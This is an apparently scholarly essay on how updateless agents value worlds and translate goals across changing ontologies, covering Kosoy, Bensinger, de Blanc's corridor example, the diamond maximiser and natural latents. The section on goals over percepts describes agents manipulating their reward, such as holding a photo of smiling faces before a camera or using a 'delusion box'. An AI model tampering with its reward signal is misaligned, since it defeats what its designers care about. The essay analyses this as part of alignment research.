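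### From all universes to one theory

The exact calculation covers the same bit sequences, x, as the glider maximiser's, with weights from the universal prior μ and a bounded utility function U. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ ∫ U(x) dμ(x) | the agent follows π ].

The integral is the average utility over all sequences. It has a definite value, but the agent can't compute it. E stands for the agent's best estimate, under logical uncertainty, of what that value would be if its algorithm followed π.

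Suppose the agent has made observations O, which lead it to a physical theory T. Kosoy first restricts the choice to the agent's responses to inputs that include O, though the integral still covers every universe. She notes that a full updateless agent would have to choose its behaviour in all universes at once. The restriction is harmless if responses to different inputs don't interact, but sometimes they do. In LessWrong's coin game, where the agent has to pick the same amount on both faces, the best response to heads depends on the response to tails.

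The obvious next step is to replace the universal prior with μ_T, the weights that T itself gives to possible histories:

V(π) ≈ C + E[ ∫ U(x) dμ_T(x) | the agent follows π ].

C is the contribution of the universes where T is false. It is constant because the agent neglects any effect its choice has there.

Kosoy assumes that this neglect is acceptable without deriving it. The neglect can lead the agent to the wrong choice. Suppose that Omega uses the laws of physics instead of a coin. It asks for $100 in universes where T holds. In universes where a rival theory T′ holds, it gives $10,000 to any agent that would have paid under T. By the exact calculation, the agent should pay if the T′ universes have more than a hundredth of the weight of the T universes. The approximation puts T′ into C, so the agent refuses to pay whatever the weights are.

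With an ordinary coin, the agent still pays if T leaves the toss open and μ_T covers both results. The approximate agent is therefore updateless about everything T leaves open, but it has in effect updated on T. This has a benefit as well as a drawback. If Demski's Lizard World has different physics from ours, it also becomes part of C, and the lizards can no longer interfere with what the agent does on Earth.

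### Converting between encodings

Kosoy also rejects the simple replacement because T and U may encode the universe differently, even if both concern the same objects. T's weights apply to sequences that use an encoding natural for T, while the utility function is defined on sequences that use an encoding natural for U.

Two of the encodings in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* show how this goes wrong. T describes the Game of Life and prints 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. U treats a cell as alive if the sequence up to and including its digit contains an odd number of 1s. For four cells that are dead, alive, alive and dead, T prints 0110. Under U, this means dead, alive, dead and dead. When a whole history printed by T is decoded with U, the gliders vanish and the grid seems to break Conway's rules everywhere.

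The exact calculation doesn't have this problem, because the universal prior also covers programs that print the same universe in U's encoding. Replacing μ with μ_T throws those programs away. Kosoy's repair is to put the conversions back. Let F be a set of programs that turn one sequence into another, including the program that changes nothing. Adding a conversion f to a program leaves it about 2^(−|f|) of its weight, where |f| is the length of f. One can therefore split the universal prior into basic programs and conversions applied to them. To avoid counting anything twice, the basic programs exclude those that already consist of a conversion applied to something else. Using T's weights for the basic part gives

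V(π) ≈ C + Σ 2^(−|f|) · E[ ∫ U(f(x)) dμ_T(x) | the agent follows π ],

where the sum runs over all f in F.

The split follows, at least approximately, from the properties of the universal prior. Taking the sum outside the agent's estimate needs a further assumption. In ordinary probability theory, the average of 2X is always twice the average of X. This rule is less obvious when X is a mathematical constant that the agent can't compute precisely, because doubling also takes computation. Kosoy expects it to hold approximately because doubling takes so little computation, and she requires the conversions in F to be easy to compute for the same reason. A conversion that involved factoring wouldn't qualify, because an agent can know a huge number exactly and still have no idea what its largest prime factor is.

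F must also be large enough to contain the conversion that U needs. Both requirements are easy to meet for two encodings of the Game of Life. They may conflict when T describes particles and U concerns people, because a routine that finds people among particles could be slow as well as hard to write. The derivation does not guarantee that a fast one exists.

The sum for the Game of Life might look like this, with invented lengths. The agent can press a left button, which produces ten gliders, or a right button, which produces none. The correct conversion prints a 1 whenever a cell differs from the one before it, which turns 0110 into 0101. Suppose any misread history scores −3 whatever the agent does.

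| Conversion | Length in bits | Weight | Score for left | Score for right | Weighted advantage of left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 1 | 1/2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Swap 0s and 1s | 5 | 1/32 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Print a 1 at each change | 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 0 | 0.0098 |

The agent presses the left button. The correct conversion has less than 0.2% of the total weight, but it determines which button the agent presses because only its scores depend on the choice. This is what Kosoy means by saying that the right re-encoding will be the dominant term.

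She doesn't prove that it will be, and the table gets this result by giving misread histories the same score for both buttons. The unconverted sequence has 512 times the weight of the correctly converted one, so if pressing left lowered the unconverted score by more than about 0.02, the agent would press right. At a penalty of 0.1 for each cell that breaks the rules, that takes an average of only one fifth of an extra faulty cell. Gliders could easily cause more than that, since each live cell that T prints changes how U reads all the cells after it. An empty grid prints as all zeros and looks empty in both encodings, so the agent might prefer to clear the grid. This difficulty comes from combining a utility function that penalises nonsense with a prior under which nonsense is often shorter than the intended reading. The approximation doesn't create it, since the exact calculation has the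 same weights.

### Initial conditions

The sum requires a T that assigns a probability to every history, and most physical theories don't. They give equations for how a state changes over time but don't specify the initial state. Kosoy therefore adds a "cosmology", a set of weights over initial conditions. Her example is a grid world where each cell's initial state is random and independent of the others.

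The choice of cosmology can matter as much as the laws. If each cell in the Game of Life starts alive with probability 1/2, a given block of nine cells forms a particular glider with probability 1/512. If each cell starts alive with probability 1/100, that probability falls to about one in 10 billion. Conway's rules are the same in both cases, but an agent deciding whether to search an unexplored region for gliders should reach opposite conclusions in the two.

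The universal prior does offer some guidance here, because it contains programs that fill the starting grid from random bits in many ways and gives more weight to the shorter ones. When Kosoy makes one cosmology part of T, she replaces that mixture with a single member of it. The agent's observations may justify this, but someone has to show that they do, just as for the laws.

Some cosmologies don't single out one starting state. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) describes how inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, generically predicts an infinite space. Regions the size of the one we can observe would then realise every possible set of initial conditions, and an identical copy of you would live about 10^(10^29) metres away. The question becomes how common each kind of region is, rather than which initial conditions are the real ones. The equations for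 what happens inside a region don't give those frequencies, so the theory of inflation has to supply them.

As with Boltzmann brains, the agent chooses for all its copies at once, and the copies' regions may differ in everything it hasn't yet seen.

### Finding the agent in the physics

Kosoy acknowledges that her approximation still lacks something a physical theory has to provide, a bridge between the theory's description of the universe and the agent's experience.

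The writer Rob Bensinger had explained the need for bridges a year or so earlier, in a series of posts on a problem he called naturalized induction. Nate Soares also took up this problem in a 2015 report. Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four and tries to predict the next group. The first group is cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. If black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, then the southern tile is black, the western and northern tiles are white, and the eastern one is grey.

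This bridge is simple, but it requires fairly complicated laws for how the tiles change. A more complicated bridge fits the same colours with simpler laws. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they make different predictions about what it will see next.

In an invented example, the simple bridge takes 5 bits and its laws take 40, while the complicated bridge takes 15 bits and its laws take 25. If the weights depend on total length, the second hypothesis gets 32 (2^5) times the weight of the first. If they depend only on the length of the laws, as they would on a list of world programs with no bridges attached, it gets 32,768 (2^15) times the weight.

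Bensinger warns that if complicated bridges carry no penalty, an agent could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot, each of whose atoms corresponds to some complex experience. But an agent that insists on extremely simple bridges will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states. Programmers can't avoid this trade-off by building in one fixed bridge, because they aren't certain of the physics and the agent's hardware may change. Even an AI that looked at its own transistors through a microscope would need a hypothesis about whether a positive voltage was a 1 or a 0.

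Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, mainly targets Solomonoff's method of prediction, which takes a stream of inputs and looks for programs that would produce it. He calls a reasoner "Cartesian" if it can't locate its own computations in the world, and his example is AIXI, which relies on Solomonoff's method. AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because a program that matches all the inputs so far and then halts is longer than one that matches them and carries on. A specialist on AIXI replied that one can represent death as an endless black input with the worst possible reward, and that any learner might make this mistake before finding out what anvils do. This is a good reply about the anvil, but AIXI would still represent death only as something that happens to its inputs, not as the destruction of the thing doing the predicting.

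In the discussion of Bensinger's series, Dai argued that updateless decision theory doesn't need special bridges for agents, because logical consequences extend to physical objects. For example, someone who knows Fermat's Last Theorem can predict that no computer will find a counterexample. The agent must still recognise which physical systems run its algorithm, but Dai considered this part of the general problem of applying mathematics to the physical world, which any intelligent system must solve.

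Yudkowsky thought this might deal with part of the problem. It left open how to identify processes equivalent to the agent inside a universe, and how to reason about atoms and larger objects together. He also asked what happens when the agent acquires a new sensor. Dai had suggested putting a device in front of the algorithm to convert all sensory data into a fixed digital format, but a policy defined on the old inputs doesn't determine what to do with the new ones. Yudkowsky suggested that the agent might instead build a successor with the extra sensor, which would raise all the unsolved problems about agents that build other agents.

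In a much later comment on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, Dai gave another reason for treating the agent as an algorithm. An AI can know its own source code, but even a superintelligence couldn't know every detail of itself as a physical system. Dai admitted that this leaves no obvious way to apply the theory to humans, who don't know their own source code, and that this made him somewhat suspicious of the whole approach.

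Kosoy's formula already works the way Dai describes. It conditions on the agent following π, which covers every part of T's histories that depends on π, wherever it is. The formula therefore needs no separate bridge to be well defined, as long as the agent's logical estimates are well defined. The agent still has to work out which patterns of particles those parts are, and Drescher's predictors showed how unclear that can be.

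The first post ends with a plan to handle bridges through a "Cartesian approximation", which would treat the agent as separate from the rest of the universe. Later posts were to apply the method to quantum mechanics and eternal inflation, but Kosoy doesn't seem to have published any of them. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she and Alexander Appel published in 2021, points out that it takes about as many bits to connect an agent's observations to a random clump of dust in space as to a robot. An agent that relies on bridge rules would therefore at first find both equally plausible, and would need a lot of data to rule out the dust. The theory presented there is Kosoy's later attempt to do without such rules. She explains it in an interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

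### Weighing quantum branches

Quantum mechanics would have been a demanding test of the method. Suppose a physicist measures the spin of a silver atom, which can come out as up or down. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch. Physicists can calculate from the equations which kinds of branch will separate and stay separate. They can also calculate a number for each branch, called its amplitude, and they usually treat the square of its size as the probability of that result. But if both branches are real, an agent that cares about both has to decide what the squares mean for its choices.

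Let the squares be 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. A ticket pays $20 in the down branch, and the agent has to buy it before the measurement. If the agent values money equally in both branches, the most it should pay depends on how it weights them:

| Weighting | Up | Down | Most it should pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 |
| Second power of amplitude | 0.9 | 0.1 | $2 |
| Tenth power of amplitude | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | $0.0003 |

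All three agents accept the same equations. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have tried to derive the second-power weighting from axioms about rational choice, but an agent with one of the other weightings would have to reject at least one of those axioms.

Participants in a 2010 exchange on LessWrong argued about whether physics or preference settles the matter. One of them appealed to "mangled worlds", the economist Robin Hanson's idea that larger branches disrupt those that become too small, destroying the people, computers and other complex things in them. Probability would then come from counting the surviving instances of something, and wouldn't depend on what anyone expects or wants. The participant warned that someone who preferred the tenth power would quickly be mangled, with no branches left in which their decisions worked as intended for long.

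Nesov replied, "So what?" He said that not everyone cares about what happens in this world, and that an agent can influence a world without existing in it. He thought that minds that evolved like ours find the usual probabilities natural, but that a different mind could understand our theories about those probabilities and still pursue something else. The other participant agreed that caring about the real world and not about Tolkien's Middle-earth was arbitrary, but expected that a decision theory with no notion of reality would split into many versions, and that tiny differences in framing would then lead people to act in completely different ways.

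The threat of mangling gives an agent that uses the tenth power no reason to switch to the second. Suppose the physicist measures 100 such atoms. The agent gives 99.8% of its weight to the single branch in which every atom comes out up, and will stake everything on it. By the usual rule that branch has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the agent is ruined in almost every branch. But the branch it cares about most also has the largest amplitude, which makes it the least likely to be mangled, and the agent does well there. Hanson's idea, if correct, would determine which branches last. That would be a reason to use the second power only for someone who already wanted to do well in as many surviving branches as possible.

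Observations can favour one rule over another if the agent's list includes both. Suppose some programs on the list weight branches equally and others, which are 30 bits longer, use the second power. An agent that has seen 90 ups and 10 downs is choosing only for branches with that record. Each such branch has 2^(−100) of the weight of an equal-weight program and about 2^(−47) of the weight of a second-power program. Even after the penalty for the extra 30 bits, the second power counts for about nine million times as much in the agent's decision. As with Dai's urn, no weight on the list has changed. If the list had contained only programs that weight branches equally, the agent would still be willing to pay $10 for the ticket, however long its record.

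## De Blanc's corridor: translating a goal into a new model

Kosoy's formula sums over many conversions and relies on the right one to dominate. One could instead search for a single good translation and use only that. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already worked out a way to do this for very simple models.

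The term "ontological crisis" comes from this paper. In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* now also applies the term to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God.

Programmers can write a utility function by hand only for an ontology they understand, but an agent that can never change its ontology isn't very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with an ontology its programmers understand and later replaces it. For example, they might tell it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is easy to state in terms of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum theory, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined, and the new ontology may not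 include them. The agent has to translate its goal before it can tell which states are good.

### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its percepts, the inputs it receives. The possible sequences of inputs stay the same when the agent changes its mind about what causes them. AIXI works this way, since it maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel.

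De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an agent rewarded when its video input shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable agent would put a photo of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there.

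*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more formal version of this argument by Ring and Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Its average reward would be lower without the box, so a reward-maximising agent uses the box. Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, but the conclusion is hard to avoid for an agent that cares only about the reward it observes.

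A richer goal over percepts helps only partly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over the history of its actions and percepts, so the agent's designers no longer need a reward channel. But two worlds that respond to every action with the same percepts still get the same utility, so a real rescue and a perfectly faked one would be equally good.

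Such a goal also needs a rule for histories that stop, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite number of percepts. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a risky one gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If the agent gets no reward after the interaction ends, always taking the safe action has an expected value of 1, and always taking the risky one has an expected value of 2/3. If the agent instead rescaled the probabilities to exclude the chance of stopping, the risky policy would have a value of 2. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this chance of stopping usually corresponds to a chance of death.

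Goals over percepts also fit badly with updateless decision theory. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai points out that agents like AIXI refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The discussion below his post gives a simpler case. An agent that cares only about its own pleasure is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent is equally likely to become either copy, so it values the generous choice at 1 and the selfish one at 0.5. The copy that chooses will prefer the selfish option, so the agent has a reason to change itself before it is copied. Dai's design can't accommodate indexical values like this agent's, which depend on what "I" will perceive.

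### Models with a finite number of states

De Blanc keeps the agent's goal defined in terms of the world and tries to translate it into the new model. His method applies to what he calls finite state models, in which the world is always in one of finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol x, the model moves to a new state that depends on x and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. Both the new state and the sensor symbol may be partly random.

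Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each motor symbol x has a transition matrix T^x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that x takes the model from state j to state i. An output matrix A gives the probability that each state produces each sensor symbol. Strictly speaking, the method does not cover the agent's temperature goal, because temperature varies continuously and De Blanc leaves continuous models to later work.

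Let O0 be the old model, with n0 states, and O1 the new one, with n1 states. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O0. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, which makes φ an n0 × n1 matrix whose columns each add up to 1. The translated utility is U composed with φ. The value of a new state j is therefore

U′(j) = Σ φ_ij · U(i),

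where the sum runs over the old states i. In other words, each new state gets a weighted average of the utilities of the old states it resembles.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism, so it should match each state with its counterpart.
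3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He thinks the third requirement will apply in practice because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore the other. This is plausible for the models' predictions but less so for their hidden states, which can differ even when the predictions so far agree, as in Cai's two hypotheses about its tiles.

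### Scoring a translation

The method adapts bisimulation from computer science. *AI in a vat* (2025) states the exact version for models with inputs and outputs. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of outputs and the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. Merging equivalent states does not change how the model behaves.

De Blanc needs an approximate version because a new model seldom reduces exactly to the old one. He adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and calls it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can then translate the present state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the combined operation, φ⁻¹T0^xφ, should be close to T1^x. The same should hold when using the new model to predict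 the old one. The sensor readings should match too, so A0φ should be close to A1, and A1φ⁻¹ to A0.

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) · log(P(k)/Q(k)).

When P gives one result for certain, this is just −log of the probability that Q gives to that result. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a quarter costs 2 bits, while a probability of zero costs infinitely many. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

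Σ D(T1^x ‖ φ⁻¹T0^xφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σ D(T0^x ‖ φT1^xφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹),

where both sums run over the motor symbols x. The paper's displayed formula has φ⁻¹A0φ and φA1φ⁻¹ in the sensor terms. That must be a slip, since the extra map on the left applies to states and A0φ already gives sensor symbols, so the dimensions don't match. The version here follows the paper's text.

A commenter on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, the LessWrong post that introduced the paper, asked why de Blanc had picked this measure, which gives different results if P and Q are swapped. The asymmetry matters less than it seems, because the whole sum is symmetric in the two models, and swapping them just swaps φ and φ⁻¹. The choice does affect which errors the method tolerates, since it penalizes a vague map moderately but never allows a map to rule out something that actually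 happens.

### Four squares become five

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end. Less plausibly, it might stop one square short, since the corridor is longer than it expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

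He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making changes that reduce the sum. The search got stuck in several different places. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
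| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, and the new middle square maps almost evenly to the two old middle squares. The original goal gives a utility of 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others. Its translation gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the rest, so the agent goes to the right end.

This is the correct answer, but the goal was easy to translate. The agent can see when it is at the right end, and the sensor terms alone are enough to match the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other. A goal of seeing the right end would have led to the same behaviour in both corridors without any translation.

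A goal that the sensors can't settle is a better test. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the second square. Its translated utility is the second row of the table, so new square 2 is worth 1 and new square 3 is worth 0.503. Old square 2 was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, but no square in the longer corridor is both. Only new square 2 will do if the agent was there to use a socket at the left end with a short cable, and only new square 3 will do if it was there to watch a door two steps from the right end. The method gives the same answer in both cases, because U records which square was good but not why.

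Averaging also changes goals that come in degrees. If the old squares were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 because the agent wanted to be as far right as possible, the new ones are worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4. The two steps next to the middle are worth half as much as the outer ones. An agent in new square 2, offered a gamble between squares 1 and 3, would now want a two-thirds chance of square 3. With equal steps, it would have accepted a one-half chance. In general, no state in a new model can be better than the best state in the old one, however much larger the new world is.

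The maps make poor predictions in the middle of the corridor. If the agent moves right from new square 2, it arrives in new square 3. Going through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.283, and new square 4 a probability of 0.715. Such errors are unavoidable because two old squares must represent three new ones.

De Blanc observes that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers it. This holds better for the old model than for the new one, where the middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. Even in the old model, the losses could accumulate. If the agent returned to believing in four squares and translated its goal a second time, "stand in the second square" would be worth 0.851 in the second square and 0.142 in the third. An agent can avoid this by keeping its original utility function and translating from that each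 time.

### One goal for every world program

De Blanc suggests something similar for practical use. Before turning the agent on, the programmers would specify a utility function for one concrete ontology and use the method to translate it to every other ontology the agent might come to believe in. The agent would have a complete utility function from the start and would never face a crisis.

An updateless agent needs this kind of translation. Its programmers could write U for a model they understand, find a separate φ for each world program on the list, and add up the translated utilities over the program's execution history. The results would be the functions ui in Dai's weighted sum. They would all be on the same scale, which would also determine how good one world is compared with another.

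But the method assumes that every model has the same motor and sensor symbols, and a world program needn't have any. A program that computes the motion of particles would first need a bridge to those symbols. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging is even harder to fit in, because it never calls S when the coin lands tails, so there is no motor symbol and there are no matrices T^x to compare. One could count the prediction of S's answer as a motor symbol, but that requires deciding which computations count as the agent, which was Drescher's problem. The method is therefore hard to apply to just those worlds that distinguish an updateless agent from an ordinary one.

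The old and new models also have to share a time step. If each step in the new model covered half the distance of a step in the old one, two new steps would correspond to one old step, but the sum compares steps one to one. De Blanc lists this, along with replaced sensors and motors, as an issue for anyone extending the method.

He also acknowledges that the calculation is intractable for large ontologies. The corridor requires two matrices of 20 entries each. A world made of 100 switches has 2^100 states, so a map from it to the four-square corridor has about 5 × 10^30 entries. The search can also stop at different local optima, so its random starting values may affect what the agent ends up wanting. An agent that fixes its list in advance would permanently keep any such error.

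A list of every program includes worlds that contain nothing like a corridor. De Blanc's search still returns its best map for these worlds, and that map still assigns utilities. He gives no rule for deciding when a translation is too poor to use, whereas Kosoy's glider maximiser has an explicit penalty for cells that break the rules of its home universe. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a different approach, in which designers specify what they value and the agent matches those specifications to structures in its learned model. The paper accepts that such specifications build in assumptions about the environment and won't work in every environment. That may be acceptable for an agent in the physical world, but not for one that has to value every program in advance.

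Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought that changing ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for a specific algorithm was at best highly premature. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he meant to open the discussion. Four years later, Soares described the paper as a preliminary examination of a problem that remained open.

The deepest difficulty is that the method doesn't guarantee that a structural match preserves what the agent valued. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove such a guarantee for a different problem, inferring a person's values from feedback, when a suitable linear translation exists. De Blanc has no comparable theorem, and his method fails in some simple cases. Suppose a button switches a lamp on and off in a closed room that the agent can't see into, and the agent wants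 the lamp to be on. Its new model describes the circuit as in state a or state b, and pressing the button switches between them. Matching a with "on" and b with "off" gives a perfect score, but so does the reverse. The first requirement forbids using the labels to choose, so the agent may end up wanting the lamp to be off.

Also comparing the two models' starting states would fix this example. It wouldn't help where a map is only approximate, because the sum doesn't include U. Confusing two states adds the same number of bits whether the agent is indifferent between them or cares only about the difference. One could give more weight to errors that affect utility. U supplies those weights for the old states, but the weights for the new states would have to come from the translated goal, which the search is supposed to find.

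## The diamond maximiser and concepts that survive a change of model

De Blanc's map can fail because it matches the structure of two models without regard to what the agent valued. A goal whose meaning is clear from the start also helps. In *Diamond maximizer*, on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) chose the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He asked for a program that would pursue this goal given practically unlimited computing power, and he considered writing one a difficult open problem.

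Diamond has a precise physical definition. Arbital counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The value of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A simplified version of the problem runs the agent on a computer the rest of the world can't interfere with, and leaves out other agents and predictors. The main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means finding the diamond in whatever model the agent comes to use.

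### From atoms to nuclei and beyond

The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or, even if they do, how the agent's model represents it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs. If AIXI has a webcam, the programmers know what a hypothesis's output means, because it has to match the webcam's bits. The hypothesis may also contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but no general rule would find it. A program could even predict well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation works out the webcam's next bits, and counting the diamonds would then require reading that civilisation's thoughts.

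The programmers could avoid this by fixing the form of every hypothesis. Suppose they know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics. They allow only universes of classical atoms, in which each atom has a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, and the agent's score is the number of type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic and gives it a fixed rule linking these universes to its webcam input.

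In a classical universe, the agent would make diamonds. In ours, experiments would soon give results that no simple arrangement of classical atoms explains. The agent's simplest remaining hypothesis would be that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what the agent would do in our universe as a result.

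Arbital points out that the agent behaves exactly as if it believed in universes made of quarks but valued them all equally. This is another case where only the product of weight and utility matters.

A more sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says no formula for it is known. It is hard partly because the new model contains distinctions the old one lacked. The atomic model has one kind of carbon, while the nuclear model has several, including carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes carbon-14, but programmers who knew only chemistry would never have considered whether to include it. The choice could matter a great deal, because neutrons can turn nitrogen into carbon-14. A maximiser that counts carbon-14 has a reason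 to convert the nitrogen in the air, although half of the carbon-14 would decay back into nitrogen within about 5,700 years.

Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone used to valuing whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. If they then redefine "person" in terms of those parts, they are also deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, even if they don't notice.

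The nuclear definition could run into the same trouble. If protons turn out to be patterns in something more basic, there may be patterns that only partly resemble a proton. The problem can also arise without new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would have to rebind its goal whenever it found a more efficient way to represent diamond. The agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would first have to identify the programmers in the new model. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, identifying them raises the original problem again.

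A commenter on the page thought the difficulty arose only because the diamond example leads people to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in it. An agent could instead learn from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to, and use the same method again when its model of physics changed. This is a strong reply for an agent that updates, but an updateless agent also needs to assign value to programs in which it never receives the relevant perceptions, such as the tails program in counterfactual mugging.

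An updating agent can also wait until it discovers nuclei and then translate its goal into the one theory it then believes. An updateless agent needs a translation for every program on its list from the start. Suppose the list contains a world made of nuclei and an equally weighted world made of something unfamiliar. In the first world, Omega asks the agent for 100 kilograms of diamond. In the second, Omega gives it 10,000 kilograms of a hard, clear crystal if it would have paid in the first. The agent should pay if a kilogram of the crystal is worth more than a hundredth of a kilogram of diamond. It has to make this comparison even though it lives in the world made of nuclei and will never see the crystal.

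### What Soares formalised

Soares uses diamond in the same way in his 2015 report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. The two problems are how an agent can learn about a universe that contains it, and how it can achieve goals there. To formalise either one, Soares wants a way to score agents, which requires a set of possible environments, a weight for each, and a measure of success in each. These correspond closely to the list, the weights and the utilities that Dai's agent needs.

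Soares first sets out the versions in which the agent is separate from its environment. In Solomonoff's prediction problem, an environment is any program M that prints bits, and the score of an agent A is

Σ 2^(−|M|) · S_M(A),

where |M| is the length of M and S_M(A) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that A gave to the bits M actually printed. In Hutter's version the agent also acts. The total reward it collects, R_M(A), replaces S_M(A), and the sum covers only environments where that total always lies between 0 and 1.

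Neither score suits an agent that is part of its world. A predictor that considers only programs taking at most t steps per turn will itself take more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor must also take more than t steps per turn, so the predictor assigns its own existence a probability of zero.

Soares also describes a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires a huge calculation, and a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Hutter's environments can't represent this game, because they respond only to the agent's outputs and not to the heat it gives off while computing them. Dai's world programs can include the hardware and the thermometer. But Dai's formula compares only the agent's possible outputs, so the mathematical intuition would have to estimate how hot the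 agent would get producing each one.

Soares leaves all three parts of the score open for agents inside their worlds. Nobody has a precise account of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm, and it isn't certain that every possible reality is a program. He proposes measuring success by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others, added up over time. But Hutter's framework describes an environment's history by a program and a record of actions and observations, neither of which indicates where the atoms are. Soares expects any detailed model of our world to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, with many edge cases, but he has no method for finding it.

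### Natural latents

We can make progress on part of this problem by asking which concepts must reappear in another model. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment. Both models predict two observable quantities, X1 and X2, and explain them with latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when Alice can be sure that her latent variable, Λ_A, is a function of Bob's, Λ_B, without knowing what Bob's is.

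They define two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The observables are independent once the latent is known: P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each observable is enough to determine the latent: Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

A latent that satisfies both is called natural.

For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Alice draws a coin without knowing its kind and flips it in two batches, X1 and X2. Once the kind is known, one batch says nothing more about the other, so the kind of coin satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy only approximately, because a batch can mislead. The error is the uncertainty that remains after seeing one batch, written H(Λ | X1) and measured in bits:

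| Flips in each batch | Remaining uncertainty about the kind of coin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.469 bits |
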